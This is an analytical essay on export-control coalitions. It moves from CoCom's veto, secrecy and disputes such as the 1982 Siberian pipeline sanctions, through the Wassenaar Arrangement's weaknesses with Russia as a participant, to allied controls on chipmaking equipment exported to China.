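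### Fear, the veto and secrecy

Nearly all CoCom's members belonged to NATO, and Japan had its own alliance with the United States. Because they feared the Soviet Union, limiting exports to the Soviet bloc seemed sensible to them, and they lost little business by doing so because the market was small. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts trade with the Warsaw Pact at no more than 10% of members' total trade.

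In the late 1970s the Office of Technology Assessment asked officials and executives in West Germany, France and Japan about CoCom. The sample was not statistical, but the answers were similar. Nobody in the German or French government questioned the need to keep weapons from communist countries. Asked whether things would be different without CoCom, people generally said "yes, but not much", since each government would still control arms by itself. Fear of the communist countries therefore united the members more strongly on the munitions list, where they needed the committee least, than on dual-use goods.

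The embargo also helped Japan refuse sales without giving offence. If Moscow or Beijing pressed it to sell ships or aircraft of obvious military value, Japan could point to the CoCom list.

The veto gave exporters some protection against competitors in other member countries. A French firm that lost a sale because another member objected could expect France to object if a German firm tried to make the same sale. In practice, the United States used the veto most. In 1977 it objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused. French officials suspected some members of vetoing sales of products they could not yet make themselves, then dropping their objections once they could.

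A government that couldn't accept a veto could declare a national-interest exception and let the sale go ahead. A State Department official estimated that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, they kept a difficult case away from the committee. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest level.

Secrecy helped CoCom keep its members together. German officials thought that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because national parliaments would have to debate the embargo and France would not acknowledge it in public. Italy, where the Communist Party had just won almost a third of the vote, was even more reluctant to acknowledge its membership, although CoCom's president was Italian.

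Secrecy also made suspicions of cheating hard to dispel. Many American executives believed, mostly on anecdotal evidence, that French, German and Japanese firms broke the rules with their governments' help. Because governments settled suspected violations in private, honest firms had no way to clear themselves.

### Giving way over China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee (ChinCom) and restricted trade with China and North Korea more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, a gap called the China differential. The differential was awkward for Britain, which had recognised the communist government. An article from those years, republished by the New Statesman (2026), calls British policy "self-contradictory" and harmful to the country's economic interests. After the fighting stopped, the differential was also hard to defend on strategic grounds, since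 the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on to China.

In April 1957, under pressure from Britain and Japan, the United States offered 14 allied governments looser rules for trade with China but asked for tighter ones for the Soviet bloc in Europe, according to a press report, *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*. It kept its own ban on all trade with China. A meeting in Paris on 17 May ended without agreement. Five days later, according to another press report, *Trade with China*, a British minister told Parliament, "We are not going to fritter about with this problem", and said the government would reconsider its whole position if the disagreement continued.

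Britain then acted alone. On 3 June 1957, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that firms would get licences to sell China anything that did not need a licence for the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). CoCom as a whole dropped the differential that year, and ChinCom stopped working as a separate body.

The United States could have vetoed the change, but a veto would not have made Britain apply the stricter rules. Washington tolerated the British decision, and CoCom survived.

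The United States also made smaller concessions. By the 1970s European firms wanted to sell computers in the East, and Washington let Britain export its slower models while keeping strict control over faster ones. The historian Frank Cain argues in the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* that it did this to keep Britain engaged with CoCom. Such a concession adds little risk if the slower machines have little military use, but it also makes the control threshold depend partly on what an ally happens to manufacture.

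### American control over re-exports

American law still applied to many goods after they left the country. A French firm that had bought an American component under licence needed a new licence from Washington to sell it on, as if the firm were American. Since much French technology came from the United States, this gave Washington power over sales that CoCom allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that this power also caused much of the resentment.

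German officials complained about delay and unpredictability. They found the American criteria unclear, and they objected to re-export licences that depended on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. Their example was the attempt by Sperry-Univac, an American company, to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. President Carter refused the licence in July 1978, while he was using export controls to protest the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. He reversed the decision in April 1979.

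French officials also criticised the refusal, though a French firm eventually won the contract. Some Europeans suspected that Washington had used the delay to scare off competitors, but the French win is evidence against this. The French also complained more generally that American companies could sell to the East through European subsidiaries while Washington held up their French rivals' licences. France preferred general guidelines that left each government free to decide on individual sales.

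The grievance was not yet common in Japan, which had followed the American lead since the war and had no public debate on the subject. But Japanese firms were starting to compete with American ones in large computers, and according to the chapter, they were likely to question more often whether American objections were really about security. There was little sympathy in Tokyo for tighter controls.

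Washington had already tried once to stop an energy project outside CoCom's rules. In November 1962 it wanted allies to stop selling wide steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which was to carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would say no in CoCom. West Germany, the ally most open to American pressure, made its firms cancel signed contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The pipeline was about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

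### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union planned a 3,000-mile pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe that would triple its gas exports there. European governments wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, and the region's engineering firms were short of work. Hardt and Gold (1982) estimated in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines could be worth $10–15 billion. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that Moscow would spend the earnings on Western technology.

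Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan blamed Moscow, and at the end of the month he banned American sales of equipment for refining and moving oil and gas. General Electric lost $175 million of orders for rotors and other parts for the pipeline's gas compressors. The French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make the rotors under a General Electric licence, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American designs. According to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), the State Department had opposed this step in February, partly because it was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures.

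Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of Reagan's, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." In July France ordered its companies to deliver on schedule, and Italy said it would honour its contracts. In August Britain ordered four companies to do the same. Dresser France's parent company in Texas told it to stop work, but the French government used a 1959 requisition law to make it finish 21 compressors.

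The European Community (1982) sent Washington a legal protest on 12 August, arguing that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do, and that neither basis covered European companies working in Europe. It said that possessing American goods or designs did not change this, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". The protest also pointed out that the United States forbade its own companies to join other countries' boycotts, and that Washington had based the new rules on foreign policy rather than national security. Most of these arguments would apply equally well to today's foreign direct product rule.

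Later that month a ship left Le Havre with three compressors. The United States cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, a state-owned French company, from all American goods, services and technology. Four senior officials then advised Reagan to soften the penalties. When Italian, British and German firms shipped equipment in September and October, they lost access only to American oil and gas technology.

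By November Secretary of State George Shultz had negotiated a compromise with the allies. They would study common policies on trade with the East, including credit and controls on oil and gas technology, and sign no new gas contracts during the studies. Minutes of the National Security Council (1982) for 9 November record Shultz saying that the sanctions had been useful, but that the Soviet Union would eventually finish the pipeline, and that sanctions still in force then would look like a failure. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought that the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies worked around them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger believed that only the pain the sanctions caused had moved the allies, and he called the deal "an agreement to consider an agreement", apart from the pause in gas contracts.

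Even that pause was incomplete, since several governments wanted letters confirming that deals already under way did not count as new. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. His administration had predicted they would delay the pipeline by up to two years, but Ed Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that a significant delay was unlikely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the Soviet Union as "virtually unaffected".

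In 1951, the United States had supplies that Sweden and Switzerland badly needed, and it used them privately to get promises that the two governments could deny making. In 1982, by contrast, it publicly threatened companies whose own governments could order them to do the opposite of what it demanded. A company in that position will usually obey the government of the country where its factories are.

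### Why CoCom ended

CoCom outlasted the pipeline dispute by more than 11 years, and ended because its members no longer wanted to hold Russia back. At a summit in Vancouver in 1993, President Boris Yeltsin complained that the embargo was harming Russian reform, which Western governments by then wanted to succeed. A senior State Department official told the Senate that the United States and its allies had concluded that CoCom "could not be sustained" (Davis 1994, *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World*).

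CoCom's members still valued drawing up lists and licensing standards together. In mid-1993 Washington proposed a broader group, including Russia, to keep arms and sensitive technology from Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Russia could hardly join CoCom, which existed to embargo it, so the members closed CoCom and set out to replace it. Sweden, Switzerland and four other countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside joined the talks on a successor in 1994. With the Eastern bloc gone, joining no longer compromised any country's neutrality.

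### Signs that a coalition is weakening

The number of open breaches is a poor measure of CoCom's cohesion, because a government could avoid a breach by not submitting a sale for review. In December 1981, after six months of debate, France approved Thomson-CSF's sale of electronic systems for controlling the flow of gas in the Soviet pipeline. It had changed the order to keep some computer technology out of Soviet hands, but it announced that it would not refer the sale to CoCom, saying the equipment was not strategic. A fall in the number of cases a member submits may therefore be a sign that it is bypassing the committee, even if meetings become more harmonious.

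Members sometimes filled orders that another member had refused. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States refused to export a steel mill and an aluminium smelter, and in 1980 French and German firms supplied them instead, according to *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, an internal American document. The allies had agreed to restrict only what was on the CoCom list. Governments tend to narrow promises that go beyond such a list when keeping them becomes expensive. In January 1982 West Germany's economics minister told the cabinet that the country's pledge not to undercut American sanctions covered only new contracts and those with an American firm as the main contractor. That apparently excluded the German compressor deal, in which General Electric was a subcontractor.

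A government that expects to defy an ally may first pass a law giving itself the power to do so. Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980 and used it in August 1982 to order companies not to comply with US sanctions. Another warning sign can be firms justifying their own violations by pointing to those of competitors, as Toshiba did in the 1980s over machine tools for the Soviet navy.

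Complaints about American motives are weaker evidence. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a German company's plan to build a nuclear power station in Kaliningrad, because the Soviet Union had never accepted international on-site inspection. West Germany dropped the project the next year, and some West Germans suspected that the real purpose of the objection had been to help Westinghouse, an American competitor. Germany, France and Japan kept making such complaints for years, and all three were still members when CoCom closed.

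## The Wassenaar Arrangement: a common list without a veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement dropped CoCom's veto over individual sales, but any of its 42 participants can still block a change to the common list. Few people worried about this until Russia, a participant, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most other participants then restricted sales to Russia, which could still block changes to the list they shared.

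### From proposal to licence

A government that wants to add an item submits a proposal. Specialists from the participating governments negotiate the wording in the Experts Group, and the annual plenary in Vienna adopts the result if no government objects. Adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

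The list has no legal force, so each government has to copy the changes into national law. The participants held their last reported plenary on 3–4 December 2025. The European Union's version of that year's changes took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade software company. Britain's was due on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the government's notice. At that pace, a chip proposed for the list in October 2022, when the American chip controls began, might not have needed a European licence until autumn 2026. BIS revised its own chip rules several times in those four years.

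Once an item is on the list, each government decides on its own exports. Suppose one government refuses to let a firm sell a listed machine to a buyer in China. It notifies the other participants, but under the founding document (copy posted by the Federation of American Scientists) they don't have to refuse similar sales. If another government licenses an "essentially identical transaction" within three years of the refusal, it must notify all participants, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. The first government therefore learns that it has been undercut only after the licence has been issued, whereas under CoCom the second government would have had to ask beforehand.

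Denial notices still warn other members' licensing officers about a buyer, and they make it a little embarrassing to approve a sale that another member has refused. But they cover only exports to countries outside the Arrangement. Germany has to notify the other members, including Russia, when it refuses a sale to China, but it doesn't have to report refusing a sale to Russia, because Russia is a member.

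### When a participant is also a target

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, kept selling sensitive items to unstable destinations, and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. The other participants cannot vote Russia out because the Arrangement decides by consensus.

It is harder to say exactly what Russia has blocked, because the participants keep their discussions confidential and the public statements from the plenaries do not mention a veto. The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The statements for 2023 and 2024 reported that the participants had updated the lists.

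The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that participants revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged to have no military significance. These changes required consensus, so Russia must have accepted them. Russia has therefore not shut the Arrangement down, but the changes named in the statement include neither AI chips nor the machines that make them. The next plenary, which will mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary, is due in December 2026.

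The European Commission wrote in its memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) that the export control regimes had made few list changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list.

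Neither names the items. The best public guide is the set of controls that governments adopted on their own after discussing them in Wassenaar. In November 2025, the EU added controls on quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, high-temperature coatings, and 3D printing. This doesn't prove that Russia objected to each of them, since some might have failed for other reasons or taken another two years anyway.

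One pair of controls does fit the suspicion well. In 2021 the participants agreed to control software for designing gate-all-around transistors, a newer type for the most advanced chips. The United States added the know-how for making those transistors to its own list in September 2024, when it was no longer waiting for the other participants to agree.

Even without Russia, the Arrangement might well have refused to list AI chips. The remaining 41 participants include India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, which have no obvious reason to restrict a mass-market product to hold China back. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, is not a participant.

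### China on the outside

Because China is outside the Arrangement, it can't veto additions to the list, but it also has no duty to report its sales, even when it supplies items that participants have refused to export.

China has also built its own export control system, with a law passed in 2020 and an October 2024 regulation that includes an equivalent of the American Entity List, according to CSIS. On 24 July 2026, it used these powers to ban exports of dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, in response to the EU's latest sanctions against Russia, which hit 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also forbids people and organisations abroad to pass Chinese-made dual-use items to the 14 EU entities. Like the United States, China now applies its export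 rules to foreigners outside its territory.

### Adopting the same controls separately

Governments that could not get an item added to the Wassenaar list have instead agreed on the technical wording among themselves and then each added the same entry to their national lists. Officials call this approach "Wassenaar minus one". The Netherlands and Japan had already acted without the Arrangement's approval in 2023, when they introduced controls on chipmaking equipment.

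The United States made its contribution on 6 September 2024, when BIS began requiring licences for quantum computers above certain sizes and accuracies, some chipmaking tools, the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, and equipment for printing metal parts. The requirement applied to nearly every destination, including allies, but BIS also created a licence exemption, Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items.

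The exemption gives a government a reason to join. If the government restricts a quantum component in the same way as the United States, its companies can buy the American version without waiting for a licence. The Battle Act of 1951, by contrast, threatened allies with a loss of aid. The exemption does little for a country that buys few of the listed items, however, and Washington alone decides whose controls are equivalent.

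EU member states may restrict goods that are not on the EU's control list for reasons of public security or human rights, and several have done so. Other member states can then require licences for items on those national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the catalogue that the Commission publishes for this purpose. But national lists leave gaps, because an exporter may need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

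The European Commission can change the common EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in treaties or as members of the export control regimes, so it normally has to wait for a regime to decide. On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as sufficient, although Wassenaar had not added the items concerned to its own list. This is a generous reading of the law, and a slightly odd one, since Cyprus does not participate in Wassenaar.

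According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Commission also wanted joint action so that no member state would face American pressure alone, as the Netherlands had over ASML's exports.

The resulting entries are numbered in their own 500 series, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The Commission added to them in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists some advanced computing chips among the additions, along with equipment for making and inspecting the masks that carry a chip's pattern in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes the British changes as part of the government's "wider international commitments".

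| In force | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | United States | Quantum computers, some chipmaking tools, know-how for gate-all-around transistors, metal printing equipment |
| November 2025 | European Union | Quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, high-temperature coatings, 3D printing |
| December 2025 | Britain | Entries similar to the EU's |
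| November 2026 | European Union | More chipmaking equipment, including tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers; more types of chip |
| December 2026 (planned) | Britain | Chipmaking equipment, advanced computing, specialised materials |

The workaround has been fairly quick by Wassenaar's standards. The EU had a rule in force less than six months after the members' declaration in May 2025, though governments had discussed the items for longer. In July 2026, the European Commission asked to keep these powers for another five years (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). However, the method still rests on a commitment by every member state, so each seems able to hold it up, and a government friendly to Beijing could do so as easily as Russia can in Vienna.

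A bigger weakness is that parallel lists do not align decisions about individual sales. An EU entry applies to every destination outside the Union, but national officials decide which buyers get a licence, so Dutch and German officials may judge the same Chinese customer differently. CSIS found that no ally had China-wide controls on advanced chips like the American ones, except Taiwan in part. Wassenaar's notices of refused sales do not help, because they cover only items on its list. Unless governments have a private arrangement, an item they control in parallel may have less protection against undercutting than a camera on Wassenaar's list.

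### The argument over a successor to CoCom

In the 2022 article *COCOM's Daughter?*, Emily Weinstein and former Commerce Department official Kevin Wolf, who ran the department's export control policy under President Obama, proposed a new regime. They argued that the existing regimes were meant to stop the spread of weapons, and never to deal with a policy like China's military-civil fusion. Russia's membership makes it unrealistic to widen their purpose. Many allies' export control laws are tied to the regimes' lists, so these governments struggle to restrict anything else. Weinstein and Wolf wanted a smaller group of close allies that make the key technologies to agree on controls and coordinate licensing and enforcement.

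Events since 2022 have weakened the legal part of this case. CSIS compared the laws of several allies and found that most can restrict advanced chips and related equipment that the regimes do not cover, as the EU's 500 series confirms. Other legal powers are missing or limited. The EU has no export control list of forbidden buyers and has to use sanctions instead, and Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. CSIS concluded that allies' willingness to act and capacity to enforce the rules, as well as missing legal powers, help explain why they lag behind Washington. A new regime could give governments a reason to change their laws, but it can't make them willing to act.

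The part about licensing has held up better. Governments have written matching control lists without a common body, but they have not shown that they can deny licenses to the same customers that way.

Lind and Mastanduno reply in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that a formal body would force allies to choose sides. They argue that China threatens the United States more than it threatens most American allies, while European and East Asian countries have more to lose in trade. Interests overlap only in a narrow area, where agreement is fragile. A government can restrict a few machines on technical grounds and keep good relations with Beijing, but it would find that harder as a member of an organisation whose purpose is to hold China back.

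CoCom's history partly supports this argument, because some members depended on its secrecy. Secrecy is mostly no longer possible, since the EU has to publish its control list. In July 2026, China retaliated one for one against sanctions that named Chinese companies, which also fits the argument. But this is a single case, and it concerned Russia rather than chips.

But allies cannot avoid the choice just by staying out of a new organisation. According to CSIS, Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries considering American-style controls, even though no formal body existed. Weinstein and Wolf's proposal also requires neither a treaty nor naming China as an enemy. Lind and Mastanduno's objection is therefore strong against an openly anti-Chinese alliance but much weaker against a quiet group of producers that compare licence applications.

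Both sides say less about whether the United States would accept CoCom's central rule. If the chip controls had worked like CoCom, President Trump would have needed every other member's consent before letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and the Netherlands or Japan could have refused. The United States used the CoCom veto more than any other member, but today it is the government most likely to want an exception for its own companies.

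American policy in 2026 also did not point towards shared decisions. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It listed import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system as possible consequences. Such threats may well produce compliance, but they give partner countries no say over the rule.

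The EU was moving more cautiously. In July the Commission was about to consult exporters on its strategic export control policy (Yang, 2026, *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control policies*). The topics included surveillance technology and the quality of member states' licensing data. Better data would help any later attempt to coordinate sales, because governments cannot tell whether they are undercutting one another without knowing what the others have licensed.

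In a modest version of Weinstein and Wolf's idea, producing countries would promise to consult one another before licensing a sale that another had refused, rather than reporting it up to 60 days later, as under Wassenaar. No country would gain a veto or have to name China, and Russia would not take part. A government could still approve the sale, but only after hearing the objections.

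## Aligning the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States began the chip controls in October 2022 without an agreement with any country whose companies could replace American suppliers. According to CSIS, an American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Netherlands and Japan joined within a year. Washington has wanted both to do more since then, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to setting them a deadline.

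### Who has to agree

Five allied governments matter most:

| Supplier | Main companies | What they supply | Controls of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, ASM International | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, most deep ultraviolet immersion machines, deposition tools | Licences since September 2023, extended in 2024 and 2025 |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon | Coating, etching, cleaning and lithography machines; light-sensitive chemicals | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
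| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | High-bandwidth memory | None as strict as the American ones, but American rules reach its high-bandwidth memory |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Manufacture of most leading AI chips | Partial; Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers since June 2025 |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Mirrors, lenses and lasers for ASML's machines | The EU list, which has included more chipmaking equipment since November 2025 |

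Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older type, print through a film of water. A ban on EUV machines alone leaves a large gap in the controls, because a factory can still make fairly advanced chips on immersion machines by printing each layer several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips.

These companies also depend on one another. ASML cannot build an EUV machine without Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers, so Germany could stop production of EUV machines even though no German company sells them.

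### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed Dutch permission to export them. After American lobbying, the Dutch government stopped granting it for sales to China in 2019. The immersion machines that Chinese companies were buying in 2022 were harder to restrict because no Dutch rule covered them.

President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers in January 2023, and officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January. They published no text, so it is hard to tell what the United States offered or threatened. In March the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament, without naming China or ASML, that the government wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted dependence and preserve the country's technological lead.

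The Dutch and Japanese governments both relied on existing laws, according to CSIS. The Netherlands used the public-security clause in the EU's export regulation, and Japan used a foreign trade act first passed in 1949.

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covers ASML's newer immersion machines and some deposition tools. Neither rule mentions China, though Japan's eases exports to 42 friendly countries and regions.

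Two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, remained outside the Dutch rule. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over shipments of these models to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. The Netherlands began requiring its own licenses for both models in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan also added certain electron microscopes and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors to its list in 2024.

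The allied controls are still looser than the American ones. Dutch and Japanese officials decide case by case, while American officials presume refusal for much of the same equipment. The widest difference is in servicing. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese factories, even machines they would no longer allow to be sold. The American rule of 2022 restricts such help. A lithography machine needs calibration and spare parts for as long as it runs, so the two governments have some influence that they have so far chosen not to use.

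### How American rules reach a Dutch machine

The United States claims authority over foreign-made goods under two rules. Under the de minimis rule, American controls normally apply to a foreign product going to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, though BIS can lower this threshold to zero for particular products. The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product or its parts were made, and it can apply even if no part came from the United States.

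ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. Suppose, using invented prices, that ASML sells an immersion machine to a Chinese foundry for $60 million, and that the light source accounts for $6 million of this and would itself need an American licence for China.

1. At the normal share of 25%, the machine does not need an American licence, because controlled American parts make up only 10% of its value.
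2. At a share of zero, the light source alone brings the machine under American control. BIS used this method for the 1970i and 1980i in October 2023.
3. Now suppose that ASML replaces the light source with a Japanese one. The machine still contains computer chips, perhaps made in Taiwan on American equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment with any such chip inside. CSIS concludes that this treats effectively every chip on earth as American.

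A Tokyo Electron etching machine would go through the same steps, with an American valve or pump in place of the light source.

The December 2024 rule would cover almost any chipmaking tool in the world if BIS had not exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia did not receive exemptions. In practice, the United States asserts its authority most fully over countries that have not adopted similar controls.

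BIS had a practical reason to extend its controls this far. Chinese firms had been getting controlled American equipment and spare parts through partners abroad, and BIS wanted to stop them. But its claim to jurisdiction over a Dutch machine whose only link to the United States is a Taiwanese chip is much weaker than the one Reagan made over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, when the European firms were at least using American designs.

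### Will foreign firms design out American parts?

If using American parts subjects a product to American export controls, foreign companies have a reason to buy parts elsewhere. This happened with satellites. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions, which largely ended their launch on Chinese rockets. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, then marketed a satellite as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. American parts makers lost business, and China could still sell launches. However, the State Department later found that some American parts in these satellites did need licences.

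The de minimis threshold affects this incentive. With a 25% threshold, a company whose machine has 30% American content gains a lot by replacing a few parts. With a threshold of zero, it gains nothing until it has replaced every controlled part, and under the December 2024 rule it would also have to find chips made without American tools. ASML, which owns the San Diego factory and also relies on it for EUV light sources, could not realistically do this for many years.

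But a strict rule encourages other companies to build a complete supply chain without the United States. Chinese toolmakers are already trying to do this, and each foreign parts maker that avoids American technology would make it easier. The rule is therefore probably safer over the next few years than over the next twenty.

### Allied-owned factories in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi, and TSMC has a foundry in Nanjing. The October 2022 rule would have cut these factories off from American equipment. BIS gave the companies one-year permissions and then replaced them with open-ended ones that let suppliers ship approved equipment without a separate licence each time.

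In 2025 BIS withdrew the open-ended permissions, effective 31 December. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. The three companies then received annual licences for 2026, so they need new American approval for 2027.

The original exemptions made it easier for South Korea and Taiwan to accept the controls, since their companies had spent billions on factories that would otherwise have lost value. The exemptions also let modern equipment into China, where a later owner might use it for other purposes. Annual licences reduce that risk and give Washington yearly bargaining power, but they expose companies again to the unpredictability that German officials complained about under CoCom. A factory that cannot upgrade will still slowly lose its value.

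### Eleven months to stock up

Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls took effect 329 days after. Chinese companies used the time to buy. Chinese customs recorded almost $5 billion of chipmaking equipment imports in June and July 2023, against $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands. ASML's quarterly results show the same rush, which continued into 2024:

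| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022, whole year | 14% |
| January–March 2023 | 8% |
| April–June 2023 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 46% |
| October–December 2023 | 39% |
| January–March 2024 | 49% |
| April–June 2024 | 49% |
| July–September 2024 | 47% |
| October–December 2024 | 27% |

ASML's quarterly machine sales to China rose from roughly €0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to €2.4 billion in the third, while its total machine sales were about €5.3 billion in both quarters. Chinese purchases stayed high after the Dutch rule began, partly because the government had already licensed some shipments until the end of the year and partly because many older machines remained legal to export.

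Stockpiling explains only part of this increase. ASML said it had filled less than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years, and caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Chinese factories were also expanding production of simpler chips for cars and appliances, which the controls did not try to stop. Even so, a buyer who expects a ban has a strong reason to order early. A House committee found in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment, most of it legally, from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

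If the three governments had announced their rules on the same day, China would have had less time to buy. But Washington would have had to delay its own rule, perhaps by most of a year, until the others were ready, and American companies would have kept selling in the meantime. Acting first also put pressure on the allies. The United States could have reduced the harm from waiting by negotiating in secret and setting a common starting date. CoCom's confidential meetings were well suited to this.

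Nobody can recall machines that China has already imported, so restricting servicing is the main control that can still affect them. This is one reason Congress now cares so much about servicing.

### Harder than CoCom, with fewer firms to persuade

China is a much bigger customer than the Warsaw Pact was, which accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China buys about a fifth of South Korea's exports and slightly less of Japan's. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). That share is well below its 2024 peak, but ASML still reported record sales of €11.7 billion for the third quarter because demand for AI chips has replaced much of the lost business. The AI boom has therefore made restrictions on China easier for ASML to afford.

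China can also hurt the suppliers by withholding goods. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States a day after BIS tightened the chip controls. Its restrictions on rare earths in 2025 led the American government to drop the controls on chip design software. In October 2026 China published draft export controls on AI technology.

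In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. The dispute did not concern AI chips or ASML, but any Dutch minister considering tighter controls on ASML will remember it. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned that "China won't just swallow this" when the Dutch moved closer to the American controls.

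An agreement on chipmaking equipment needs far fewer participants than CoCom did, because a few companies make most of the equipment, whereas CoCom dealt with thousands of manufacturers. The five largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These three countries' governments can therefore restrict most of the equipment that China cannot yet make, and the Dutch government alone can block exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

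This concentration has the drawback of turning a company's interests into national ones. ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). A foreign rule against it alarms the Dutch parliament, whereas a CoCom member's veto of a machine tool sale upset only one firm in a large industry.

The United States has also organised a broader coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands joined on 23 June 2026, and that its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, used the same trip to Washington to lobby against tighter rules for ASML. Joining Pax Silica is poor evidence that a country agrees to ban sales,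 because a ban would lose it customers, while signing a declaration about secure supplies requires it to give up little.

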